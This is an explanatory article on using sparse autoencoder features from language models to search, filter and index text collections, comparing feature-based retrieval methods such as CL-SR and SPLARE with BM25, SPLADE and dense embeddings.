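# Using interpretability features to search and filter data

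## What it means to search data with a model's features

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. One of its main tools for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that splits the model's internal numbers into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers built these features to explain the model, but can also use them to search a large collection of texts (a corpus). To find code errors, for example, they run the corpus through the model and keep the texts on which the code-error feature responds.

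Searching by a model's features finds different texts from an ordinary search. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried the query "model stuck in repetitive loop" both ways. Their ordinary search used dense embeddings, vectors that represent a whole text and whose individual dimensions have no readable meaning. It returned a text about such loops. The search by features returned an example of one, a string of French that keeps repeating the same few words. Ranking texts by a trait such as repetition or hedging, rather than by topic, is called property-based retrieval.

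### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation. The activation holds a lot of information. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to a decade of work in which a simple linear calculation on the activation recovers a word's part of speech, or which person a pronoun refers to. But individual numbers in the list don't correspond to individual concepts. One number may go up for several unrelated kinds of content, so reading the numbers one at a time doesn't show which concepts are present.

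An SAE describes the same activation with a much longer list. Write x for the activation on one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the result:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that, in the basic version, sets negative values to zero. Each entry of a is the strength of one feature on that token. Row i of W_enc determines what feature i responds to, and column i of W_dec is what feature i contributes to the rebuilt activation. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features, which the company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude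 3 Sonnet.

With that many entries to play with, rebuilding x would be easy and would teach nobody anything. What makes it informative is a limit on how many entries may be active at once. A common form of the training objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |a_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty on feature strength, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Another design, TopK, drops the penalty and sets all but the K largest entries to zero. Each token is then described by a small number of features, on average fewer than 300 in the Anthropic SAEs.

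Peng and colleagues give an intuition for why this should produce features that respond to one kind of content. A whole dataset covers a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains few of them, so an SAE that can use only a few features at a time does best when its features match the concepts that recur. If one feature stood for both dogs and tax law, then on a text about dogs it would add some tax law to the rebuilt activation, and the SAE would have to use another feature to cancel it or accept the error. Separate features for dogs and tax law avoid this problem.

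This is only a tendency, because the objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that whether the features match some particular structure is a separate question. Some concepts the model knows may also lack a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Someone searching for texts about one of the other boroughs would have to rely on a combination of related features, and even that might not work.

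### How a feature gets its label

Training yields numbered features without names. There are far too many for people to read, so another language model names them. For each feature, Jiang and colleagues collect ten random phrases on which it is active and ten on which it is not, and mark the tokens where it is active. They prompt the labelling model for the most specific and concise property that the first ten share and the other ten lack. They also instruct it to look at the words before the marks, because a feature may respond to a pattern that runs across several tokens. The answer ("mentions of dogs", for instance) becomes the feature's label. The ten non-activating phrases are needed to rule out other properties that the first ten share. Ten forum posts about dogs, for example, are also informal, short and in English.

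EleutherAI, a research group that published a set of labelling tools in July 2024, found that labels based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly were too narrow. Labels based on texts from the whole range of activation strengths were more accurate for weaker activations. To score a label, the group gives it to a second model along with a mix of activating and non-activating texts and asks which ones activate the feature.

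A label can fail this test by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The broad label is more misleading for a searcher who wants every text containing "stop". The search will return only texts with "don't stop" or "won't stop", which are correct results but leave out most of the wanted texts. Bad labels do not seem to be rare. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 features from one SAE, in which only 11.5% had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

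### From a feature to a list of texts

The searcher first runs the corpus through a reader model, the model whose SAE supplies the features. The reader model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the texts. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model for answers from Grok-4 and GPT-5, as well as for biology abstracts and short stories from Reddit. This pass takes more compute than dense embeddings, but the searcher can store the feature strengths and reuse them for other queries.

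The pass gives a strength for every feature on every token, but a search needs one number per text. Combining the token values is called pooling, and the usual method is to take the maximum. Suppose a feature has strengths 0, 0, 3.1, 0.4 and 0 on a text of five tokens. The maximum is 3.1 and the average is 0.7. If a text of 500 tokens has the same two non-zero values, the average falls to 0.007 but the maximum is still 3.1. The maximum therefore picks up a single hostile remark in a long conversation, which an average would miss. However, one stray token can also make the search return an unrelated text, and a long text has more chances to contain one.

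The next step is to choose features, either by label or by example. To choose by label, Jiang and colleagues compare the query with all the labels using dense embeddings, keep the closest labels, and optionally have a language model reorder them. Choosing by example means taking a text that has the property and finding which features are strongest on it. To check which concepts their SAEs covered, Templeton and colleagues entered a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five strongest features on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responded to. This method does not depend on a label being right, but any example has many properties, and the strongest feature may reflect the text's language or formatting rather than the intended property.

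A search often needs more than one feature to cover a subject. The Anthropic SAE with a million features had a single San Francisco feature. The one with 34 million had eleven narrower features instead, and a search with any one of them would return only part of the text about San Francisco.

The last step is to threshold or rank the texts. With a threshold, a text counts as a hit if its pooled strength exceeds some cut-off, which turns the feature into a yes-or-no tag for filtering or counting. With a ranking, the texts are sorted by strength, or by a weighted sum of strengths if there are several features.

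The choice of cut-off matters because a low one brings in text about related concepts as well as the concept itself. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it, using roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. The fit was close to perfect at high activation strengths and got worse as the strength fell. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated most strongly on text about the bridge, but weak activations could come from text about another bridge or San Francisco landmark.

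Interpretability researchers were doing this kind of search long before anyone thought of it as search. The standard way to find out what concept a unit in a network represents is to run a corpus through the model and read the texts on which the unit is most active. Templeton and colleagues draw their examples from each feature's top 20 texts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists this step as "activation retrieval" in its description of how to label features. Someone searching data uses the same step, but already knows the concept and wants the texts.

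### Explaining a model and retrieving texts

Using the code-error feature to explain Claude means claiming that the model computes with it, and that its activation is part of why Claude writes what it does. Filtering a corpus requires only the much weaker claim that the texts the feature returns contain code errors. The two claims need different evidence.

Templeton and colleagues tested separately what a code-error feature responds to and whether it affects the model's output. They first showed that the feature responded to a misspelt variable name in Python and to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. They noted that this showed only what the feature responds to. To test its effect, they forced the feature to a high value while Claude processed bug-free code, and Claude produced a made-up error message. When they set the feature to a strongly negative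 value on code with a bug, Claude predicted the output that correct code would have given.

An explanation needs a causal test of this sort, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Retrieval does not need a causal test, and successful retrieval does not count as one. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a feature's usefulness in a retriever does not necessarily establish what the original model computes. Many searches do not raise that question. For example, when researchers use Llama's features to search Grok-4's answers, those features are not evidence of how Grok-4 arrived at the answers.

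The encoder and decoder have separate equations, and a search uses only the encoder. The decoder is used in training and when someone edits a feature and feeds the result back into the model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, using labelled examples of the concept they want. On this view, the encoder detects and the decoder generates, and a feature could be good at one task and poor at the other.

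*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The first measures how closely the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens associated with its decoder column. The second measures how much strengthening the feature makes the model produce those associated tokens. Features in early layers tended to score high on the first and features in late layers on the second, but few scored high on both.

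One feature, from layer 8, responds to the word "primary" with a detection score of 0.82 out of 1, so it would do well in a search for that word. It doesn't explain why the model writes "primary", because strengthening it barely changes the word's probability. Strengthening it a lot makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature may record which word the model has just read, but that is a new claim and would need its own test.

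EleutherAI describes a feature with the opposite profile in Pythia, a small open model. It is active on otherwise unrelated prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and the labelling model failed to explain them. But its decoder column promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". EleutherAI took the feature from a circuit (a set of connected features) that other researchers had traced while studying gender bias in guessing people's professions from their biographies. In that circuit, "promotes female pronouns" is a useful part of an explanation, though it still needs causal scoring. The feature would be useless for finding texts about women, because it would return almost any text with commas in it.

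In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show why even a strong statistical link between a feature and an output generally can't replace the causal test. In their example, a Gemma 2 model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature that ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They acknowledge that they chose this example after the fact, so it is weak evidence.

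The general argument is stronger. A corpus can show how the model's output changes only along the directions in which activations vary across that corpus, and an edit usually pushes the activation in some other direction. When it does, two models could agree on every text in the corpus and still react to the edit in opposite ways, so no statistic from the corpus can determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect. A search does not have this problem because it makes no edits. It can fail only by returning the wrong texts or missing the right ones.

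### Precision, recall and average precision

Those two failures have standard measures. Precision is the share of the returned texts that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant texts that the search returns. If 100 texts in a corpus of 10,000 are relevant, and a feature fires on 60 texts, 48 of them relevant, then searching with that feature has a precision of 80% and a recall of 48%.

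| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Feature does not fire | 52 | 9,888 | 9,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 48/60 = 0.80 and recall is 48/100 = 0.48. Accuracy would not be useful here, because the feature sorts 9,936 of the 10,000 texts correctly (99.4%), but a search that returned nothing would also be 99% accurate.

Moving the threshold usually trades one measure against the other. If a stricter cut-off leaves 30 texts, 28 of them relevant, precision rises to 0.93 and recall drops to 0.28. Which measure matters more depends on the task. Low recall is acceptable for finding a few good examples of hedging, but not for removing dangerous texts from a corpus, because the texts that the feature misses stay in.

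Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. Precision can be measured by checking the texts a search returns, but measuring recall requires knowing which relevant texts it missed, and nobody has read every text in a large corpus. Templeton and colleagues had this difficulty with what they call sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature responds to text that fits its description. They rated how well thousands of activating texts fit the feature descriptions, but they offered only a basic check of sensitivity, showing that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This kind of evidence is much more informative about a feature's precision than its recall.

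Average precision also takes the order of a ranked list into account. It is the sum of the precision values at each relevant item, each calculated over the list down to that item, divided by the number of relevant items in the whole corpus. If there are three relevant texts and a five-item ranking has them in places 1, 3 and 4, the precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the average precision is (1 + 0.667 + 0.75)/3 ≈ 0.81. With the same three texts in places 3, 4 and 5, it would be (0.333 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.48. If the corpus held a fourth relevant text that was missing from the first list, the divisor would be 4 and that list's score would fall to 0.60.

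Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this score over a set of queries. Jiang and colleagues use it to compare features with dense embeddings on six collections of texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each. Every such score depends on relevance judgements, which are decisions about which texts meet the need behind a query. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to make these judgements.

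## Document search: editing queries and indexing by features

Early work on searching with SAE features aimed to find documents on a given subject, as ordinary search engines do. By 2024, systems that search by meaning mostly relied on dense embeddings. They embed the query and every document as vectors, then return the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's, usually measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). This method handles paraphrase well, but users who get bad results can't see which part of the query caused them, because the vectors' individual dimensions have no clear meaning.

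In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to split embeddings into readable parts by training SAEs on them. They embedded the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers with an OpenAI model and trained separate SAEs for the two fields. The SAEs they studied most had between 3,072 and 9,216 features, of which 16 to 64 were active on any one abstract. Each embedding covers a whole abstract, so each feature has one strength per abstract without pooling, but nobody can trace a feature back to the sentence that activated it.

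### Testing labels by prediction

To edit a query, a user relies on the labels to know what the features stand for. O'Neill and colleagues used GPT-4o to write each label from the five abstracts on which the feature was strongest and some on which it was inactive. As in EleutherAI's test, a second model then used the label to predict where the feature would be active. They gave this model, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, three abstracts that activated the feature and three that did not, and it rated its confidence for each from −1 (certainly inactive) to +1 (certainly active).

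The score for a label is the correlation between these confidences and the truth, coded as −1 or +1. Perfect prediction scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The median label scored 0.85 to 0.98 in astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 in machine learning, depending on the SAE. Labels for smaller SAEs with fewer active features scored higher, probably because those features were coarser and so easier to describe.

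This test often passes labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to papers on dwarf galaxies and its label is "galaxies". The three inactive abstracts are drawn at random from all of astrophysics, so they will often be about stars, planets or instruments, and the label will pass. It would fail more often if the inactive abstracts were about other kinds of galaxy, and a searcher is likely to care about the distinction between those and dwarf galaxies.

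### Editing a query

Once the SAE has split a query's embedding into features, a user can change the strength of one and have the decoder turn the result back into an embedding. The decoder is linear, so changing feature i from h_i to h_i′ moves the query embedding q to

q′ = q + (h_i′ − h_i) w_i

where w_i is the feature's decoder column. If the system scores a document d by its dot product with the query, the document's score changes by (h_i′ − h_i)(w_i · d). Raising a feature therefore lifts each document in proportion to how far its embedding points along w_i, and lowering the feature does the reverse. An astronomer who gets too many simulation papers could lower a simulation feature and leave the rest of the query alone. Unlike filtering, this kind of edit depends on the decoder column, so the label has to fit that column too.

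O'Neill and colleagues tested such edits on 50 literature queries in each field. For each query, they retrieved the ten closest papers, then picked two features at random from those whose labels had scored above 0.9 in the prediction test. They set one feature that was active in the query to zero and raised another that was unrelated to the query to a value of up to 5. They then retrieved ten papers with the edited query and showed both lists to a language model, which had to pick out the raised or lowered feature from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change. The feature edits gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting when the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original.

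So the edits had a recognisable effect on the results. But the experiment did not measure whether the papers were relevant, and because the features were random, the edits did not reflect changes anyone wanted. A list could score well by being full of papers on the added concept, even if none of them answered the original query. The comparison at equal cosine similarity probably also favours feature edits, because they move the vector only along the chosen directions. A rewritten query has to be embedded again, so incidental changes of wording shift the vector too.

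A subject often has one broad feature and several narrower ones that tend to be active with it. O'Neill and colleagues call this group a feature family, and they repeated the test on whole families. Accuracy was about the same as for single features, but only lowering a family, not raising it, worked better than rewriting the query. They suggest that removing a subject means removing all its narrower parts, while adding it doesn't require adding every part.

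Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) measured the relevance of search results in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*. They used embeddings from the BGE model and the MS MARCO dataset, which contains 8.8 million passages and a large set of questions for which people marked the passages that answer them. Their main score was mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and MRR is the average over all queries.

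In one experiment they raised each query's strongest feature in the passages known to be relevant. MRR reached its maximum of 1.0 at the largest setting. This was almost inevitable, because the edit made only the relevant passages more similar to the query. In a second experiment they edited the query instead, raising the feature that was most active in the relevant passages. Scores improved at first, then fell once the edit was about twice a feature's typical strength. This is closer to what a user would do, but a user doesn't know the relevant passages in advance and would have to choose the feature by its label.

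Kang and colleagues also tested edits in case studies. For the question "What is the primary focus of a university education?", raising a feature labelled with words about jobs and salaries increased the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three. Raising one labelled with words about growth and learning increased the number of passages on those topics from three to five. But with a different embedding model and a question about the success of rehabilitation therapy, raising a feature labelled "energy, transformation, healing, vitality, balance" left the number of related passages at zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit is not guaranteed to have the intended effect. A later paper, *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, describes re-ranking search results by fixing chosen features at set values, without retraining the embedding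 model.

### Training the SAE to preserve rankings

An SAE never rebuilds an embedding exactly, and even a small error can change search rankings. If two passages score 2.0 and 1.9 for a query, an error that lowers the first score to 1.8 reverses their order. The usual training objective doesn't account for this, because it measures the error on each embedding separately.

Kang and colleagues therefore added a term that compares queries with passages. For a query q and a set of passages D, they turn the scores f(q, d) into shares that add up to 1:

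P(q, d) = exp f(q, d) / Σ_{d′∈D} exp f(q, d′)

They compute the same shares from the rebuilt embeddings q̂ and d̂, and penalise the difference:

L = Σ_q Σ_d P(q, d) log [ P(q, d) / P(q̂, d̂) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the rebuilt embeddings give every passage the same share as the originals. The comparison used 16 passages per query to limit computation.

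The original embeddings had an MRR of 0.361 on MS MARCO, and the embeddings rebuilt with 128 active features reached 0.346. Kang and colleagues also skipped the decoder and scored each passage by the dot product of its features with the query's. This gave 0.331 with the new term and 0.276 without it. On a selection of datasets from BEIR, a group of search benchmarks from different fields, the features scored 0.298 and the original embeddings 0.370. Searching by features alone therefore lowered the score by about 8% on MS MARCO, which the SAE was trained on, and by about 19% on the BEIR datasets.

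### Using features as index terms

If features can rank passages without the decoder, a search engine can store them the way it stores words. A traditional engine keeps an inverted index, which lists, for every word, the documents that contain it. To answer a query, the engine looks up only the lists for the query's words and ignores every document that appears in none of them. The standard way to score the documents it finds is BM25, a formula from the 1990s:

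BM25(Q, D) = Σ_{t∈Q} IDF(t) · f(t, D)(k₁ + 1) / (f(t, D) + k₁K_D)

K_D = 1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl

IDF(t) = log [ (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) ]

The sum runs over the query's words. f(t, D) is the number of times word t occurs in document D. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the tenth occurrence adds much less than the first, and k₁ controls how quickly the gains shrink. K_D adjusts for the document's length |D| relative to the average length avgdl, so that long documents don't score higher merely because they contain more words, and b sets the strength of this correction. The inverse document frequency, IDF, gives rare words more weight. N is the number of documents, and n(t) is the number that contain t. A word that occurs in half of all documents gets an IDF of zero.

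In the formula, t can be a feature instead of a word. Then t is the feature's ID number, f(t, D) is its strength in the document, and n(t) is the number of documents in which it is active. The feature's contribution to the score is usually also weighted by its strength in the query.

In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000 texts of equal length and the query is "womb growth". Text A reads "The uterus expands during pregnancy" and shares no word with the query, so it scores 0. Text B reads "Growth of the steel industry". If 99 texts contain "growth", the word's IDF is ln(901.5/99.5) ≈ 2.20. One occurrence in a text of average length multiplies this by 1, so text B scores 2.20.

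Suppose the query activates two features with equal weight, one for the uterus (active on 9 texts, IDF 4.65) and one for growth in general (active on 99 texts, IDF 2.20).

| | Uterus feature | Growth feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, strengths | 4 | 1 | |
| Text A, contributions | 4.65 × 8.8/5.2 = 7.87 | 2.20 × 2.2/2.2 = 2.20 | 10.07 |
| Text B, strengths | 0 | 2 | |
| Text B, contributions | 0 | 2.20 × 4.4/3.2 = 3.03 | 3.03 |

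Text A now ranks first by a wide margin because it shares the rare feature. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) gives a real case of this kind. The query was about when the "womb" rises in pregnancy, but the right passage used the word "uterus", and BM25, which matches words, failed to find it. The query and the passage shared features labelled as uterine anatomy, growth, and pregnancy milestones, and the paper's feature-based system found the passage.

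### Accuracy and cost of a feature index

Park and colleagues built Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR) on SimLM, an embedding model for search. They trained SAEs on SimLM's vectors for the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and about half a million training queries, then indexed the features and scored them with a variant of BM25. The "Efficient" version keeps about 23 features per passage, and the "Max" version keeps about 65.

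The baselines for CL-SR were BM25 over words and SPLADE, which uses a language model to assign weights to words, including related words that the text doesn't contain. SPLADE requires training on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. CL-SR needs no such training, although SimLM had already been trained on such examples. The tests used MS MARCO questions and two years of the TREC Deep Learning track, where trained assessors graded the passages for relevance. The TREC score, nDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results, and it equals 1 for a perfect order.

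| System | MS MARCO, MRR of top 10 | TREC 2019, nDCG@10 | TREC 2020, nDCG@10 | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 over words | 0.183 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.67 GB |
| SPLADE (v2, max) | 0.340 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 2.60 GB |
| CL-SR Efficient | 0.343 | 0.643 | 0.593 | 0.57 GB |
| CL-SR Max | 0.368 | 0.686 | 0.634 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM embeddings | 0.411 | 0.714 | 0.697 | 26.0 GB |

CL-SR does far better than BM25 over words and about as well as SPLADE, with a much smaller index. It loses some of SimLM's accuracy on every test. CL-SR's scores in the MS MARCO column are probably slightly too high, because Park and colleagues tuned k₁, b and a similar setting for the query on the same questions they used for the reported scores. On TREC 2020, SPLADE scored higher than both versions of CL-SR.

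How much search time a feature index saves depends on the hardware. On an ordinary processor, a search took 118 milliseconds with CL-SR Efficient, 164 with SPLADE and 924 with SimLM. On a graphics card, SimLM took only 5.6 milliseconds. A feature index is therefore most useful when memory is limited or no graphics card is available for the search itself. All three systems still need a neural network to encode the query, which took about 4 milliseconds on a graphics card.

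To test whether features help when a question and its answer passage use different words, Park and colleagues selected the 988 of 6,980 questions for which BM25 had not ranked the right passage in its first 1,000 results. On these, CL-SR Max had an MRR of 0.143, compared with 0.106 for SPLADE and 0.185 for SimLM. They describe CL-SR Max as on par with SimLM here, which is generous because its score was 23% lower. Its advantage over SPLADE is clearer and fits the idea that a feature can link different words for the same thing.

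### Retraining the reader model around fixed features

CL-SR leaves the embedding model as it is. Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, took a general language model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with an SAE that other researchers had already trained for interpretability, and adapted the language model to search. They call the system SPLARE. It copies the design of SPLADE but replaces the vocabulary of words with the SAE's 131,000 features. If w_ij is the strength of feature j on token i, the text's value for that feature is

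u_j = max_i log(1 + ReLU(w_ij))

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The logarithm keeps one very strong activation from dominating, much as k₁ does in BM25. The score of a document is then the dot product of its values with the query's, and BM25 plays no part.

Formal and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and trained the language model so that SPLARE's scores would reproduce the ratings of a slower model, which reads a query and document together and rates how well they match. They also penalized having too many active features. By default, SPLARE then keeps the 40 strongest features of each query and the 400 strongest of each document.

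For a fair comparison, Formal and colleagues trained a word-based SPLADE on the same Llama model in the same way. When both were trained only on English data, they tied at 52.9 on the English search tasks of MTEB, a large public benchmark. SPLARE scored higher on the multilingual tasks (56.3 to 54.3), and also in medicine and law. It scored lower on code (55.1 to 57.3) and chemistry (70.0 to 75.9). Training on data in many languages narrowed most of these gaps and put SPLARE slightly ahead on chemistry, but it remained behind on code. The researchers examined failures on code and found that the strongest features were too generic. An SAE trained on code might do better, but they did not test one.

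The advantage across languages makes sense because a word index has separate entries for the same idea in English and Tamil, while one feature can respond to both. On XTREME-UP, which matches questions in less-resourced languages with English passages, SPLARE scored 58.6 and the word-based baseline 56.2. For one Tamil question about how many Indians had died under British rule, SPLARE ranked the right passage fourth and SPLADE ranked it 23rd. SPLADE's matches included separate entries for "Indian", "Indians" and "indian".

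SPLARE scored 62.3 on the multilingual tasks, which put it among the ten best models on that leaderboard in March 2026, but well behind the best dense embeddings in its comparison, which scored 70.9. Searching 8.8 million passages took about 5 milliseconds per query. That excludes the time to run the query through a 7-billion-parameter model, which is a real delay for a search engine. Cutting each document to 100 features lowered accuracy by only 2%, against more than 6% for the word-based baseline, so there is room to shrink the index.

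### Where the ranking ability comes from

SPLARE's results may come more from the retraining than from the features. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by training neither the reader model nor the SAE on relevance. They took three existing search models and trained an SAE on each model's token activations from general web text, which took under two hours on one graphics card. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 16 active per token. For each text, they added up each feature's strengths across the tokens, took the square root of the sum and applied BM25.

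They also tried taking the maximum over tokens, the usual choice for spotting a trait, and found it slightly worse than the sum. This is plausible for subject search, because a document that returns to a subject in every paragraph is more likely to be about it than one that mentions it once.

The test was BEIR, with 15 datasets, scored by nDCG@10. BM25 over words averaged 0.419 and a recent version of SPLADE 0.502.

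| Reader model | Its own scoring | BM25 over its features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, without search training | – | 0.245 |

For Contriever, an older embedding model, the features clearly performed better than the embeddings they came from. For Nomic, the lead is too small to mean much. Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25's settings for each dataset. On the 14 datasets for which they also report results with default settings, Nomic's features average 0.536 with tuned settings and 0.527 with the defaults, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scoring. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token instead of one per text, performed better with its own scoring than with its features.

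BERT, the control, is a general language model with no training for search, and its features did much worse than plain words. So the ability to match questions with answers comes from what the reader model has learned rather than from the SAE, and search training evidently helps a good deal. BERT is small and old by current standards, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind most published SAEs. Still, it suggests that an SAE built to explain a chatbot may not rank documents well without further training.

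LIMIT is a benchmark built to expose the weakness of representing a text as a single vector. Each document is a long list of one person's attributes, and the queries are about those attributes. Contriever's embeddings put only 2.7% of the relevant documents in the first 20 results, while BM25 over Contriever's features put 51% there. The token activations contained information that the single vector had lost. Searching by plain words still did best, at 95%, as expected on a task that consists of matching exact terms.

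BM25 also depends on how often its terms occur. If every feature were active on the same number of documents, IDF would give them all the same weight and have no effect on the ranking. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law: the r-th most common word occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. Clavié and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern in their features, with a few that are active almost everywhere and a long tail of rare ones. Kang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in their own features, though with fewer very common features than there are very common words.

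On five datasets, Clavié and colleagues' features from Nomic averaged 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with a plain dot product, while SPLADE did better with the dot product (0.568) than with BM25 (0.455). They attribute this difference to term frequencies, since SPLADE's training discourages very common terms. That explanation is reasonable but not established, because switching to a dot product also removes BM25's limit on repeated terms and its correction for length. Fitted Zipf exponents don't confirm it either. Mixedbread's *Dense Retrievers Know More Than They Can Express*, a post from the company where three of the researchers work, reports exponents of 1.02 for features, 1.62 for words and 1.63 for SPLADE. By that measure, SPLADE looks more like natural language than the features do. The explanation therefore has to depend on the very common terms at the top of the distribution, which words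 and features have and SPLADE lacks.

### Good rankings without readable labels

None of these index systems uses feature labels to rank documents. Deleting all the labels and shuffling the feature numbers in the same way for queries and documents would leave every score unchanged, because the scores depend only on which features are active in both the query and the document, and how strongly. A feature with no pattern that anyone could describe still helps if it tends to be active on both questions and their answers.

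Some of SPLARE's successful matches rely on features with odd labels. For a query about PPAR and RXR, two kinds of receptor in cells, it ranked a relevant abstract fifth, while the word-based baseline ranked it 18th. The features that contributed most to the match included one labelled "references to QR codes and VR technologies" and another with a label about acne medication. The acne feature probably contributed because RXR is a receptor for retinoic acid, a form of which treats acne. The QR feature may respond to short abbreviations containing an R. A user who read these labels would probably conclude that the search had gone wrong, even though it had found the right document.

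Formal and colleagues warn that their labels, mostly written by language models, may be inaccurate or incomplete. The labels also describe how the features behaved in the original Llama. Training left the SAE unchanged but altered the activations that feed into it, so a feature may no longer respond to quite the same texts. Kang and colleagues have similarly odd labels, even though they did not retrain the reader model. One of the strongest features on a passage about divorce lawyers' fees is labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which seems to mix two senses of "court". Another label, "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", appears to describe the labelling tool's output rather than the texts.

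Labels can still be useful as a rough guide. Park and colleagues gave six graduate students the labels and strengths of a passage's features, and the students picked the passage out of ten in 94% of 600 trials. The other nine passages were random, so a general idea of the subject was often enough. In 90% to 94% of cases, the students also correctly predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query. But they could read the query and both passages too, and the reported results include no comparison with people who had only the texts, so it is hard to say how much the labels contributed.

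Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort their features into types. About a third respond to a single word, such as "bridge", and about a tenth to several ways of expressing one idea, such as "buy" and "purchase". The rest, more than half, respond to a whole subject area, such as archaeology. The researchers checked 500 of the model's classifications and agreed with all of them, though it is easier to approve a classification than to make one independently. A subject-area feature can improve a ranking when combined with others, but selecting it alone would return a great many texts.

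Without reliable labels, users mainly lose control over the search. With a word index, people can see which words matched, then add a word, remove one or exclude an unwanted meaning. Readable features would allow the same. In one case from Park and colleagues, the query was "which pathogen depends on living cells", and SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top but missed the right one, which was about viruses. The labels showed that the query and the wrong passage shared a feature for the immune system, and that the right passage had a feature for viruses needing host cells, which the query lacked. A user could then lower the immune feature or add the virus one. If the labels were wrong, the user couldn't tell which feature to change, and the ranking scores wouldn't reveal the labeling error.

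A feature index that matches queries with documents has the same limit as dense embeddings. A query about repetitive loops activates features for that subject, so the index returns texts that discuss loops. A searcher who wants a text that is itself stuck in a loop has to select the repetition feature directly.

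## Searching chats and documents for a described property

A searcher who knows that the repetition feature exists can easily select it directly. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that finds suitable features from a query in ordinary words. It compares the query with the feature labels, rather than running the query through the reader model as a feature index does. It then ranks texts by the strength of the features whose labels fit, so the results depend on the labels.

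### Searching by description

Most search benchmarks pair a question with a passage that answers it, or a text with another of similar meaning, so the query and the correct result share a subject. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead studies queries that describe a text in general terms. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this work with the query "a company which is a part of another company", for which a correct result is "Pecten (company), a subsidiary of Sinopec". An article explaining what a subsidiary is would be closer to the query in subject, but it would be wrong because the searcher wants a specific company that fits the description.

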